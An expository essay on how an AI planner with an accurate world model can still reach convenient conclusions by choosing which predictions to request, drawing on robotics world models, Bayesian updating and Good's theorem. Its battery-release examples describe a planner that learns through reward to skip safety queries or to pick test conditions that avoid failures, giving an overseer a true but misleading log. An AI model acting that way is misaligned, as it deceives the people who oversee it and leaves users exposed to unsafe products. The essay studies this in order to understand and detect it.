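# Biased search by a planner with an accurate world model

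## What it means to search selectively without holding a false belief

Many AI systems that plan have a world model and a planner. The planner sends the world model queries, which are requests for predictions about what is true or what will happen. It then compares the predictions and chooses an action. The planner's conclusion is the judgement it acts on or reports, which is based only on the predictions it requested.

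A planner can reach a convenient conclusion, meaning one that serves its goal or reward whether or not it is true, even if every prediction its world model gives is accurate. This can happen because the planner chooses which queries to make, how much computation to spend and when to stop. The search is biased when those choices depend on which conclusion would serve the planner's goal or reward. Psychologists study a similar phenomenon in humans called motivated reasoning, in which what people want to be true influences what they conclude. For a machine, words like "want" and "belief" are shorthand. A planner wants an outcome if its score rises with that outcome, and a belief is whatever the world model would predict if the planner queried it.

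### One decision, from question to action

Both parts are easy to see in V-JEPA 2, a system from Meta that can control a robot arm. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder turns a picture into a large array of numbers, called features, that summarise what the picture shows. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on less than 62 hours of robot arm video. The predictor takes the current features, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and outputs the features of the next video frame. The encoder and predictor together make up the world model.

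The planner starts from a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup held in the gripper. It draws 800 possible movements at random, queries the predictor about each one, and measures the distance between the predicted features and those of the goal photograph. It keeps the candidates with the smallest distances and draws 800 new ones from the region around them, for ten rounds in total. This is called the cross-entropy method. Planning a single movement took 8,000 queries and 16 seconds on one graphics card. The arm then moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner repeats the search. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%.

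The same method works with much larger models. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters and gave the planner only a photograph of the final state. The earlier system had needed intermediate goals for the harder tasks. With their largest model, a real robot arm grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50% and completed a pick-and-place task in 27%.

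By the tenth round of such a search, most queries are about movements similar to the best ones found so far. The predictor could also predict the outcomes of other movements, but the planner doesn't need those predictions. This is sensible when choosing a movement, because the goal should guide a search for a good action. But a planner may well use the same machinery to check whether a claim is true, and the goal should not guide that search.

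### Keeping reward out of the predictions

Insulation means training the world model only on its prediction errors, so that reward never adjusts its predictions. For example, most people would like to find their wallet full of cash, yet nobody keeps opening an empty one all day, expecting cash each time. The part of the mind that predicts what the wallet contains learns from what the person sees on opening it. If it predicted cash and there is none, the error corrects the prediction. The wish for cash plays no part in that correction, though it may still influence what the person thinks about or looks at.

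In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander describes someone who travels to lion country and gets mauled by a lion. The pain should weaken whatever part of his brain proposed the trip, since in ordinary reinforcement learning, plans that turn out worse than expected lose influence. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so if the same displeasure trained his visual system, he would gradually stop recognising lions. Perception should therefore learn from whether it was accurate, even though planning should learn from how well things go.

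How strictly brains keep to this division is unsettled, and in people the separation is probably a matter of degree. In a reply that Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, a commenter argues that looking at a lion mostly "isn't reinforceable" by the main reward signal, and that any reinforcement comes from a separate signal that favours noticing scary or exciting things. But *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* quotes a 2016 review by Marblestone, Wayne and Kording that reports reward signals even in the primary visual cortex. The same review cites work suggesting that the visual cortex learns basic object recognition without reward.

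In a machine it is a design choice, and one can look it up. The predictor in V-JEPA 2 is insulated. During training, its error on each frame is

‖predicted features of the next frame − actual features of the next frame‖,

and training changes the predictor's weights to make this distance small. (A second term does the same for predictions two steps ahead.) The robot videos carried no information about reward, about the task or about whether the attempt had succeeded, and they included failures. During planning, the cost is

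‖predicted features after the movement − features of the goal photograph‖.

The two formulas look alike, but in the second the predictor's weights are now fixed, so the planner can lower the distance only by changing the proposed movement. A predictor that predicted success for every movement would make this distance very small, but nothing in the training favors such predictions.

*LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes another reward-free system, points out that many other world models assume training data with reward signals. Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that plays Minecraft, uses such data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a network to predict video, then trained it to also predict the actions and rewards recorded in the data. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning inside the network's simulated game. During this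 stage they froze the shared network and updated only the small output modules that choose actions and estimate future reward. Dreamer 4 therefore learns about reward by prediction, as it learns about trees and lava. The researchers also designed the network so that its video predictions cannot use information about the current task.

Half of the training clips came from the whole dataset and half from clips in which the player accomplished one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues trained the video prediction only on the unselected half, "to avoid optimistic generations". A network that learned how Minecraft works from successful clips alone would presumably overpredict success, even if every clip was genuine and its weights were never trained on reward. Insulating the world model therefore depends on the choice of training data as well as on the training signal.

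### False beliefs, unasked questions and partial answers

A planner can end up with a bad plan because the world model is wrong, and insulation does not rule that out. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners on several published world models by carrying out the current plan after every round of the search. In one task, the planner had to find a way through a door between two rooms. Its plans worked in 56% of cases after 11 rounds but in 39% after 30, while their predicted cost kept falling. The planner keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted cost. Some of these are good plans, but others rank well because the model underestimates their cost, and a longer search finds more of these. Predicted cost was almost useless for telling the failures from the successes. The failing plans in this task exploited position labels in the training data that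 did not match the pictures.

The planner held a false belief about whether the plan would reach the goal. A longer search made the problem worse, but a correct model would have removed it.

A planner can also fail to use correct information that its world model already contains. *FARM* (2026) investigates whether the internal state of a frozen robot world model already distinguishes attempts that will succeed from those that will fail, clearly enough for a small added network to detect the difference. If it does, the model doesn't need correcting. But a planner that only compares predicted images with a goal image will miss this information, and may proceed with an attempt even when the model's internal state indicates that it will fail.

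In biased search, a planner draws a conclusion from some true answers without seeking others. For example, a planner might ask how a new battery behaves when overcharged, learn correctly that it behaves well, and recommend it without asking what happens when it overheats. The world model would have predicted the effect of overheating accurately too, and the planner may even have correctly weighed the evidence it had. Inspecting the world model would reveal no errors, because the fault lies in which questions the planner asked. Leaving a question unasked is not a fault in itself, since no planner can ask everything, but it is bias when the planner does so because of where the answer might lead.

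### What a single test can do to a probability

In the battery example, a planner gains by releasing a new battery design. Given what the planner knows so far, the design has a prior, or starting, probability of 0.40 of being safe and 0.60 of having a dangerous flaw. The planner can use the world model to predict whether the design would pass a particular test, and the prediction will be correct.

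Only 80% of safe designs pass the test, and 30% of flawed ones also pass. A flawed battery can pass because the test doesn't provoke its flaw. These figures describe how well the test separates safe designs from flawed ones, and they don't reflect errors in the world model.

Bayesian updating turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after the result is in. Picture 100 designs like this one, of which 40 are safe and 60 flawed. Of the safe ones 32 pass, and of the flawed ones 18 pass, which makes 50 passes in all. A design that passes is therefore safe with probability 32/50, or 0.64. Among the 50 that fail, 8 are safe, so a design that fails is safe with probability 0.16. In the usual notation,

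P(safe | pass) = (0.80 × 0.40) / (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.64

P(safe | fail) = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.16

Before the query, each result has a probability of one half, so the average of the two possible posteriors is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.40, which equals the planner's prior.

This is no accident of the numbers. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule its name and a short derivation. (Statisticians know it as a case of the law of total expectation.) Every safe design either passes or fails, so

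P(safe) = P(safe and pass) + P(safe and fail)

= P(safe | pass) × P(pass) + P(safe | fail) × P(fail).

The left side is the prior, and the last line is the average of the posteriors, each weighted by how likely it is. The two must be equal for any test, and the same argument works for a test with ten possible results or a series of tests.

Choosing an easier test would not raise the planner's expected confidence that a design is safe. Suppose that 95% of safe designs pass the test and 80% of flawed ones do too. The design passes with probability 0.86, but a pass raises the probability that it is safe only from 0.40 to about 0.44. A failure, with probability 0.14, lowers it to about 0.14. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss cancel. As Yudkowsky puts it, one can seek evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it, because no plan can raise one's expected confidence.

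People do break the rule, as his historical example shows. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, since witches try to seem virtuous. A planner would make the same mistake about the battery if it counted a pass as evidence of safety and a failure as evidence that the test was badly designed. One can detect this error by checking whether the planner's changes of mind are predictable in advance. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for language models based on the idea that, for a reasoner who follows the rule, the expected change in belief is zero whatever the starting belief.

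A biased search need not involve any such mistake. The planner in the battery example can update correctly on every answer and still benefit from choosing which questions to ask. The rule fixes the average of the posteriors, but not how far apart they are or how often one is high enough to justify a release. If a probability of 0.64 is enough for release and 0.40 is not, the query creates an even chance of release where before there was none.

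When the answers are accurate and the planner updates on them correctly, it controls three things. It chooses what to ask, so it can request the overcharging test but not the overheating test. It chooses where to use its computation, so it may examine one design or line of argument in great detail and the alternatives only briefly. It also chooses when to stop, such as right after a pass, although conservation of expected evidence also limits what it can achieve that way.

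## Why a planner might come to prefer a biased search

A planner that controls its own queries can slant them, but it may have no reason to. A planner prefers one way of searching to another if it expects more reward from it, or if training has made it more likely to search that way. A well-known theorem implies that a planner never gains by avoiding a free query if it uses the answer only to improve its own decision.

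### Why free information should never hurt

Suppose releasing the battery design has a value of 10 if it is safe and −20 if it is flawed, while holding it back has a value of 0. The design is safe with probability 0.40, so releasing it without asking anything has an expected value of 0.40 × 10 − 0.60 × 20 = −8. The planner does better to hold it back.

Now suppose the planner can make one free query that reveals for certain whether the design is safe. The answer is yes with probability 0.40, in which case the planner releases the design and earns 10. Otherwise it holds the design back and earns 0. Its expected payoff is 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 0 = 4, so the query is worth 4.

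The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of such a query can't be negative. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version in a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea in the 1920s in a note he never published.

The proof compares two formulas. If the planner decides now, it has to pick one action to cover every possible answer, and the best it can expect is

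max over actions of [ Σ P(answer) × expected payoff of the action given that answer ].

If it asks first, it can pick a different action for each answer, and expects

Σ P(answer) × [ max over actions of the expected payoff given that answer ].

Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the first is the maximum of an average and the second is an average of maxima, which is never smaller. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government trying to maximize total income. A single tax regime for the whole United States can't beat giving each state the regime that produces the most income there, because the state-by-state scheme does at least as well in every state.

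The theorem also follows from conservation of expected evidence. If p is the probability that the design is safe, releasing it is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. This is positive only when p is above 2/3, so the planner's best payoff is

V(p) = max(0, 30p − 20).

On a graph, V is flat up to 2/3 and then rises. Skyrms draws a similar curve in *The Value of Knowledge* for a choice among three actions. Each action gives a straight line, and the curve follows whichever line is highest, so it can bend upwards but never downwards. A straight line between two points on the curve therefore never passes below it. A query replaces the prior with posteriors that average to the prior. This averaging stops the planner from raising its expected confidence, but given the shape of the curve, it also means the planner can't expect to lose by asking.

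A query can still have no value. Take the imperfect test that 80% of safe designs and 30% of flawed ones pass. A pass raises the probability of safety to 0.64, which is below the 2/3 threshold, so the planner would hold the design back whatever the result. A planner that valued two such tests one at a time would therefore run neither. But if their results are independent among safe designs and among flawed ones, a design that passes both is safe with probability 0.83, and running both raises the planner's expected payoff from 0 to 1.48.

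David Blackwell, another statistician, had in the early 1950s proved a related theorem comparing two sources of information. If adding random noise to the first source's answers can reproduce the second's, then every decision-maker does at least as well with the first, whatever its payoffs. The converse is also true.

Ahmed and Salow take "free" to mean requiring no money, no time and no missed opportunity. Real queries usually take some computation, and a planner that skips one because the answer isn't worth the wait is not biased. The theorem also concerns averages, so a genuine test result may still mislead the planner in a particular case.

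### When reward depends on what the planner asked

Good's proof assumes that the payoff depends on the action and the facts, not on whether the planner looked. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry but uses it up by lighting it to check. In Schwarz's example, a reader learns who the villain is from a crime novel's plot summary and then no longer wants to read the novel.

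Now suppose that the planner loses 20 for releasing a flawed battery only if its query log contains a prediction that the design is flawed, perhaps because the company penalises only the release of known defects. If the planner doesn't ask whether the design is flawed, it can release it and collect 10 either way. If it asks, it earns 10 with probability 0.40 and otherwise has to hold the design back, so asking is worth 4. The planner would therefore give up as much as 6 to avoid a free and perfectly accurate answer. It doesn't have to deceive itself to do this, since it still gives the design a 60% chance of being flawed but knows that releasing a flawed design has no penalty if the log doesn't predict the flaw.

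In practice some flaws come to light anyway. Let d be the probability that a flaw the planner never asked about still costs it 20, for example because batteries catch fire and investigators find the cause. Releasing without asking is then worth

0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × [10(1 − d) − 20d] = 10 − 18d.

This is more than 4 whenever d is below 1/3, so a company that traces a quarter of such flaws back to the planner would still be rewarding it for not knowing about them.

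*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) separates the decision value of information from its incentive value. An AI agent may care about an evaluation because the public result determines what the agent is allowed to do later, what rewards it gets or whether anyone deploys it. In the log example, the answer would improve the planner's decision, but asking for it lowers the planner's reward. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) addresses the empirical question of whether current models skip optional safety checks.

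A planner whose reward comes from a persuasive report can face the same incentive. Suppose it earns 10 whenever a human overseer approves the design, and its report has to include every answer it received. The overseer approves a design if the probability that it is safe is at least 2/3. At a prior of 0.40, an empty report won't get approval, so the planner does best to make the perfect query, which earns it 4 on average. At a prior of 0.70, an empty report earns 10, while making the query lowers the average to 7 because it might reveal a flaw. The planner therefore does better without the query when the overseer would approve the design by default, which is also when the overseer has the least reason to demand more tests.

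Information can also hurt an agent if others react to the agent having it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about strategic situations in 1960, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example with an attacker, a defender who may be strong or weak, and an AI. Without the AI, the attacker doesn't know the defender's type. Its expected payoff is 1/2 from a major attack, 3/2 from a minor one and 1 from staying away, so it makes the minor attack. If the AI learns the type and can prove it, it will reveal a strong defender, because the attacker then stays away. The attacker can therefore infer from the AI's silence that the defender is weak. The AI could avoid this by committing in advance to reveal nothing, but without that commitment the attacker has no reason to believe it would stay silent about a strong defender.

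### Keeping information from a later self

Someone may look for an answer now and act on it later, when his priorities have changed. Suppose smoking tomorrow would give him pleasure worth 4 and then damage his health by either 6 or 12, with equal probability. Today he would rather not smoke tomorrow in either case. But tomorrow he will count the later harm at only half its value, and he will smoke if that comes to less than 4.

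If he learns nothing more, he won't smoke, because the expected harm is 9 and he will count it as 4.5. He also won't smoke if he learns that the harm is 12. If he learns that it is 6, he will count it as 3 and smoke, which he considers today to be a net loss of 2. This happens half of the time, so a free and accurate answer is worth −1 to him today.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse the general problem using an agent that can find out for free how much its consumption will harm it later, but can't commit to what it will consume or learn in future. In some equilibria the agent stops learning once its beliefs reach certain values. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that these equilibria are better for its successive selves than the one in which it learns everything. Alexander describes something similar in *Highlights From The Comments On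 Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. He was on a diet and walking through the kitchen of friends who sometimes leave brownies on their counter, and he avoided looking at the part of the counter where brownies were most likely to be. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of people ignored free information about the calories in a meal.

Avoiding a query may serve a planner's long-term goal if the planner makes a new plan at every step and always gives extra weight to the next reward, or if another component with a different goal will act on the answer. A selective search therefore isn't always a mistake from the searcher's point of view, but it still gives anyone who relies on its conclusion a partial picture.

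### Exceptions without any reward for ignorance

Some counterexamples to Good's theorem leave the payoffs alone and question other assumptions. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance reveals the direction only to within one step, so someone who looks when the hand is at 53 learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so he now thinks that the number is probably even, when it is odd. If the number is even, he will think that it is probably odd. If he can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or "even" that returns a dollar if it wins, he will buy the losing bet every time he looks and neither bet if he doesn't.

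This depends on a disputed claim about perception, namely that he can't tell exactly what evidence he has received. If he could, he would realise that only a hand at 53 leaves those three possibilities open. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, drop a different assumption and show that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, for example a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

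Skyrms discusses an exception in Newcomb's problem. A player can take just a closed box, or take both it and a second box that visibly contains a thousand dollars. The closed box holds a million dollars if a fairly reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the player to take both. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good a sign they are, recommends taking only the closed box. Suppose the predictor first offers a look inside it, and her predictions are just as reliable for people who get this offer. A player who looks will take both boxes whatever is there, and taking both is a sign that the million is missing, so the evidential decision theorist refuses to look.

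The clock and the imprecise beliefs give a planner no particular reason to favor a convenient conclusion. The Newcomb player comes closer to having one, since it turns down information to avoid bad news. But these cases require unusual circumstances, while a badly written penalty is enough to make a planner's reward depend on what it asked.

### How reward can train the choice of queries

A planner doesn't have to work out that ignorance pays. Reinforcement learning can teach it to act as if it had:

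1. The planner either queries the world model about overheating or skips the query.
2. If it asks, the world model makes a prediction. Later observations of real batteries correct any error, and reward plays no part in the correction.
3. The planner releases the design or holds it back, and receives its reward.
4. Training compares this reward with the average and makes the choices that led to above-average reward more likely, including the choice in step 1.

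A planner that already acts sensibly on whatever it knows might start out asking in half of its training runs. Under the log rule, runs with a query earn 4 on average and runs without one earn 10, so the overall average is 7. Because asking earns 3 less than this average and skipping the query earns 3 more, each round of training makes asking a little less likely, until the planner hardly ever asks. The world model stays as accurate as before. With the original payoffs, the same procedure would teach the planner to ask, because asking earns 4 and skipping the query earns 0.

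Researchers already build agents with this division of training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, trained a language model to predict what happens next in text-based tasks, such as household chores, and then froze it. A small added component chooses how many steps ahead the agent looks before each action. Reinforcement learning trains this component and the agent's choice of actions together, using the reward

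task reward − λ × (number of steps looked ahead) − a small fixed charge,

where λ is the price of looking one step further. With one small language model, the resulting agent completed 85% of the household tasks, against 68% for an agent that only imitated experts.

Reward doesn't shape the world model, but it directly shapes how much the agent uses it. The penalty for looking ahead is the same whether the prediction is good or bad, so in this system it discourages long searches but not unwelcome predictions. If another part of the reward penalized unwelcome predictions, the same training would teach the agent to avoid them.

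Agima, a system presented in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), uses one model both to propose moves in a game and to generate pictures of their results. One of the games is Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers first trained the model on examples of imagining one plan or comparing two. They then rewarded it only for solving puzzles. This reward directly trained its reasoning text, but not its pictures.

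The model learned on its own to imagine one plan, carry it out if it seemed to succeed, and imagine another only if it seemed to fail. When the model imagined a second plan, the first had failed 32% of the time before this stage and every time afterwards. This is an efficient way to choose a plan, because the planner needs only one that works. But it would be a biased way to find out whether a battery is safe, because the planner would accept a good result immediately and look further only after a bad one.

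Agima also learned from reward to look for problems. A version that tries out alternative moves along the way increased these checks from 1.70 to 1.95 per attempt, and made more of them at points where a wrong move would make the puzzle unsolvable. It was rewarded for solving the puzzle, so overlooking such a move meant losing the reward.

### Why looking for failure can be harder than looking for success

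Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, believes that people's motivated reasoning arises in much the same way. *Valence & Beliefs* (Byrnes, 2023) proposes that prediction errors train the brain's world model, while reward trains actions and voluntary attention. Each thought has a "valence", roughly how appealing it is. People tend to continue with appealing thoughts and drop unappealing ones. A thought's valence is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts.

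Suppose someone wants to open a coconut and doesn't know how. He keeps the end of the plan in mind ("and then the coconut will be open") and tries different beginnings until one seems plausible. The appealing thought of the open coconut is part of every thought along the way. If it adds 5 and the effort of thinking subtracts 1, each step has a valence of 4, so he carries on.

Now suppose he has designed a widget and tries to imagine how it might fail. He has to keep the thought "and then the widget will fail" in mind, which is unpleasant because a flaw would be embarrassing and mean a lot more work. If this unpleasantness subtracts 5, each step has a valence of −6. He will probably avoid the exercise or stop as soon as he finds an excuse. Byrnes thinks this is why organisations use red teams, separate groups whose job is to find flaws and who therefore want to find them.

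V-JEPA 2's planner has a simple counterpart to this. Its search is good at finding a movement that works but can't be used to explore how a movement might go wrong, because the planner discards any candidate that seems to lead to failure.

People can also avoid a line of thought before it starts. They know from experience that if they seriously consider a good argument against a belief, they may begin to doubt the belief. If doubt would be unpleasant, perhaps because their friends would disapprove, planning ahead makes the argument itself unattractive, and they don't read it.

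Over time, biased search can damage even an insulated world model. Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent. He can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news stories about violent socialists and read the top 50. His world model will learn from these stories as it would from any others.

Byrnes also gives a counterexample to his own account. A parent whose child is late coming home may think of one disaster after another without wanting any of them to be true. He attributes this to involuntary attention, in which anxiety keeps the mind on a subject however unpleasant the thoughts are. Motivated reasoning is also weak where mistakes quickly hurt the person who makes them. Few people fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they would get wet, but a false belief about politics may never harm them directly.

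### Learning not to check

Alexander reached a similar view by asking which parts of the brain reward can train. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, he imagines someone seeing a big yellowish blob out of the corner of their eye. Turning to see whether it is a lion is an action, so reward could train it, even though its purpose is to find out what is true. Most people would turn their heads, but people who suspect they are behind on their taxes often dread opening their budgeting program.

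Alexander speculates that the brain handles an unfamiliar task like taxes partly with circuits that reward can train. Reward can't train all of the circuits involved, or people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office would convince them otherwise. But he suggests that even a task that is only "5% reinforceable" could teach people not to check.

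Several readers objected that a learner that maximises its total reward should learn to look, because failing to notice a lion is much worse than being frightened by one. This objection is close to Good's theorem, and it holds for lions. One reader added that timing matters, because a lion attacks at once, while the tax office may take years to collect.

Alexander replied with the example of someone who checks the price of his Bitcoin every day and never sells. A green arrow makes him feel rich and a red one makes him feel poor, and misreading them would cause him no later loss. Yet he doesn't start to see red arrows as green. This is good evidence that perception is insulated from reward, but reward could still teach him to check only on days when he expects a green arrow.

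Another reader compared this to organisations, where managers can find it hard to tell the person who reports bad news from the person who caused it, and discourage both until they learn the difference. A reinforcement learner has a similar difficulty when a query comes just before a disappointing result. With more experience it can learn the difference, provided that asking leads to better results on average. Under the log rule, asking leads to lower reward, so more experience only strengthens the habit of not asking.

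### Could a capable AI avoid the bias?

Byrnes doubts that anyone could design the bias out of a highly capable AI. He argues that an AI that can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking, including what it chooses to learn, will be at least somewhat susceptible to motivated reasoning, for the same reasons people are. He finds it hard to believe that an AI without this ability will ever do innovative science at a human level. His examples of such systems are GPT-4 and AIXItl, a theoretical agent that searches through all programs up to a certain length.

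GPT-4 is an old example. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to teach models to direct their own reasoning. Agima is a small example of this, since it learned from reward when to consider another plan. If such a model does innovative science, that won't refute Byrnes, because he expects systems of this kind to be susceptible.

The step from directing one's own thinking to being biased is weaker. With the original payoffs, the battery planner chooses its own queries, and its goal influences which ones it makes, but it has no reason to avoid an unwelcome answer. The dilemma therefore shows that a capable AI can search selectively. How strong the bias becomes would depend on its reward and training.

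A commenter on Byrnes's post questioned whether the bias is as fundamental as he suggests. People have only a limited ability to change how they evaluate a thought, but a designer could have an AI's thoughts scored according to what the AI is trying to do. The thought "the widget will fail" would count against a plan when the AI is choosing one, but it would count as a success when the AI is looking for flaws, so the AI would keep looking.

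Byrnes replied that he couldn't rule this out but guessed, with low confidence, that it wouldn't work. He suspected that planning and looking for flaws are hard to separate, since a thinker may need to mix them in complicated ways. The AI also has to divide its time between them, so their value has to be measurable on the same scale. He thought an AI could learn this trade-off more flexibly than programmers could hard-code it. If the adjustable score did work, he said, the result would be almost the same as an AI with good learned habits of thought, which he regards as an adequate but imperfect remedy.

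The point about a single currency is the stronger one. Even if finding a flaw earned a high score, the AI would still have to decide when to start looking and how long to continue, and its ordinary reward would train those decisions. But a single currency doesn't have to be biased. The battery planner can value a query by how much it expects the answer to improve its decision (4 in the original example) and weigh this against the computation required. Under the log rule the currency is biased, so the planner would rarely choose to start looking for flaws, and a separate score for finding them would do little good.

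Byrnes thinks the problem may not matter too much, because a sufficiently smart AI would see that accurate beliefs are useful and correct its own habits. That is plausible where ignorance puts the AI at a disadvantage, but under the log rule it doesn't, and a smarter planner would be better at recognising which questions not to ask.

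## Choosing which predictions to request

A planner can leave out an unwelcome question only if it recognises the question before seeing the answer. It often can, because it can know where a flaw would show up without knowing whether there is one. For instance, many batteries have weaknesses that appear when they get hot. A planner that knows this can tell that questions about heat are the risky ones for any new battery design, and it can avoid them without having learned anything about that design.

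Other cues also take little computation. The planner may have records of the tests that earlier designs failed. It may also run a short, coarse prediction, such as the first minute of charging, and drop the full query if the temperature starts to climb. The short prediction is also a query, so a complete log would include it. The planner can avoid queries without an explicit rule. If reward has trained it to avoid those that tend to return unfavorable predictions, the word "overheating" may be enough to make it request a different prediction.

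### Side effects, wording and weak rivals

Some consequences of a plan go unchecked because the planner's score doesn't depend on them. In Assran and colleagues' V-JEPA 2, the planner scores only the predicted end of a sequence of movements, by comparing it with a goal photograph. If the arm would knock over a glass in view of the camera, the predicted end would differ from the photograph and the plan would score worse. Knocking over a glass outside the picture doesn't affect the score, and neither does a collision halfway through that leaves no trace at the end. The planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) also scores only the last predicted state. The designers chose these scores, which treat all plans alike, so the omission doesn't make the search biased. The search would be biased if the planner could choose its own camera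 angle and picked the one that hid the glass.

The wording of a query can also exclude bad news. Suppose the planner asks whether the battery will catch fire during its first 100 charges, when most flaws appear only after years of use. All safe designs and 95% of flawed ones get through 100 charges without a fire, so a favourable answer lowers the probability of a flaw only from 0.60 to 0.59. The answer is true, but "no fires in testing" sounds like much stronger evidence in a report.

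A planner can also make a design look good by choosing what to compare it with. Suppose five of ten rival designs are safer than the new one. If the planner compares the new design with three rivals drawn at random, it ranks safest with probability 1/12. If the planner picks the three oldest rivals, and those are all less safe than the new design, the new design ranks safest every time. Planners that use the cross-entropy method always compare a plan with others they sampled themselves, so the winner is only the best of that sample.

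### Eight clean answers out of twenty conditions

The harm from a selective search depends on how someone interprets the answers. Suppose customers will use the battery in 20 conditions, each a different combination of temperature, charging speed and age. A safe design works in all 20, and a flawed design fails in 3 of them. As before, the design has a 0.60 probability of being flawed. The planner queries the world model about 8 of these conditions, and every prediction is correct and favourable.

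If the planner drew the 8 conditions at random, a flawed design could get this result only if all 3 of its failing conditions were among the 12 that the planner didn't ask about. The probability of that is

12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18 ≈ 0.193.

A safe design gets eight clean answers every time, so

P(flawed | 8 random conditions, all clean) = (0.60 × 0.193) / (0.60 × 0.193 + 0.40 × 1) ≈ 0.22.

The design is now safe with probability 0.78, which is above the 2/3 needed for release. With the same payoffs as before, releasing it is worth about 3.3.

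Now suppose the planner knew where a flaw would show up and chose its 8 conditions from the other 17. A flawed design then gets eight clean answers every time, just as a safe one does, so

P(flawed | 8 conditions chosen to avoid failure, all clean) = (0.60 × 1) / (0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 1) = 0.60.

The answers carry no information about the flaw, and releasing the design is still worth −8.

The log contains eight conditions and eight clean answers whether the planner drew the conditions at random or picked them to avoid failures. An overseer who wrongly assumes they were drawn at random will approve the release expecting a gain of 3.3 and get an average loss of 8.

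More answers would mislead this overseer further. If there is a flaw, the planner can ask about 17 conditions without including one that fails, and only an 18th query would have to reveal a failure. If the planner had drawn those 17 at random, clean answers to all of them would lower the probability of a flaw to about 0.001. Because it can choose them to avoid failures, the correct probability is still 0.60.

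Cues are rarely this good. Suppose the planner can only mark 5 conditions as risky, including 2 of the 3 in which a flawed design fails. If it draws its 8 conditions at random from the other 15, a flawed design passes all eight checks with probability 7/15. Eight clean answers then lower the probability of a flaw to 0.41, which is still too high to justify a release.

The overseer's mistake also breaks conservation of expected evidence. With a random draw, all 8 answers are clean with probability 0.52, and at least one reveals a failure with probability 0.48. Weighted by these probabilities, the posteriors of 0.22 and 1 average to the prior of 0.60. But when the planner avoids the failing conditions, the answers are always clean, so an overseer who moves to 0.22 each time could have predicted the direction of his update.

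### The rule behind the report

The general principle comes from Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. Someone who receives a report should update on the fact that a speaker with a particular way of choosing what to say has said it, and not only on the fact reported. He imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports, truthfully, that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything:

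- If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing how they landed, it is 0.89.
- If the speaker always looks for three heads to report, it is 0.59, because even a coin that favours tails produces at least three heads in ten flips 70% of the time.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 0.06.

The Monty Hall problem works the same way. One of three doors hides a prize. A contestant picks a door, and the host opens another, which turns out to be empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, she should switch, because the remaining door hides the prize with probability 2/3. If he would have opened the same door whatever was behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the prize, she should stay.

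According to a theorem that Grünwald and Halpern present in *Updating Probabilities*, someone can safely ignore the selection and update on the bare fact if and only if the report was equally likely in every situation where the fact is true. A random draw of conditions meets this requirement because the planner is equally likely to choose any of the 125,970 sets of 8 conditions out of 20, whether the design is safe or flawed.

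If the planner avoids the failing conditions, clean answers don't change the odds that the design is flawed. With a flawed design, the planner can choose from only 24,310 sets of conditions. With a safe design, an overseer who doesn't know the planner's cues has to treat all 125,970 sets as equally likely. The planner is therefore 5.2 times as likely to choose a particular clean set if the design is flawed than if it is safe. The clean answers alone lower the odds of a flaw from 1.5:1 to about 0.29:1. Accounting for the planner's choice multiplies those odds by 5.2, which returns them to 1.5:1, or a probability of 0.60.

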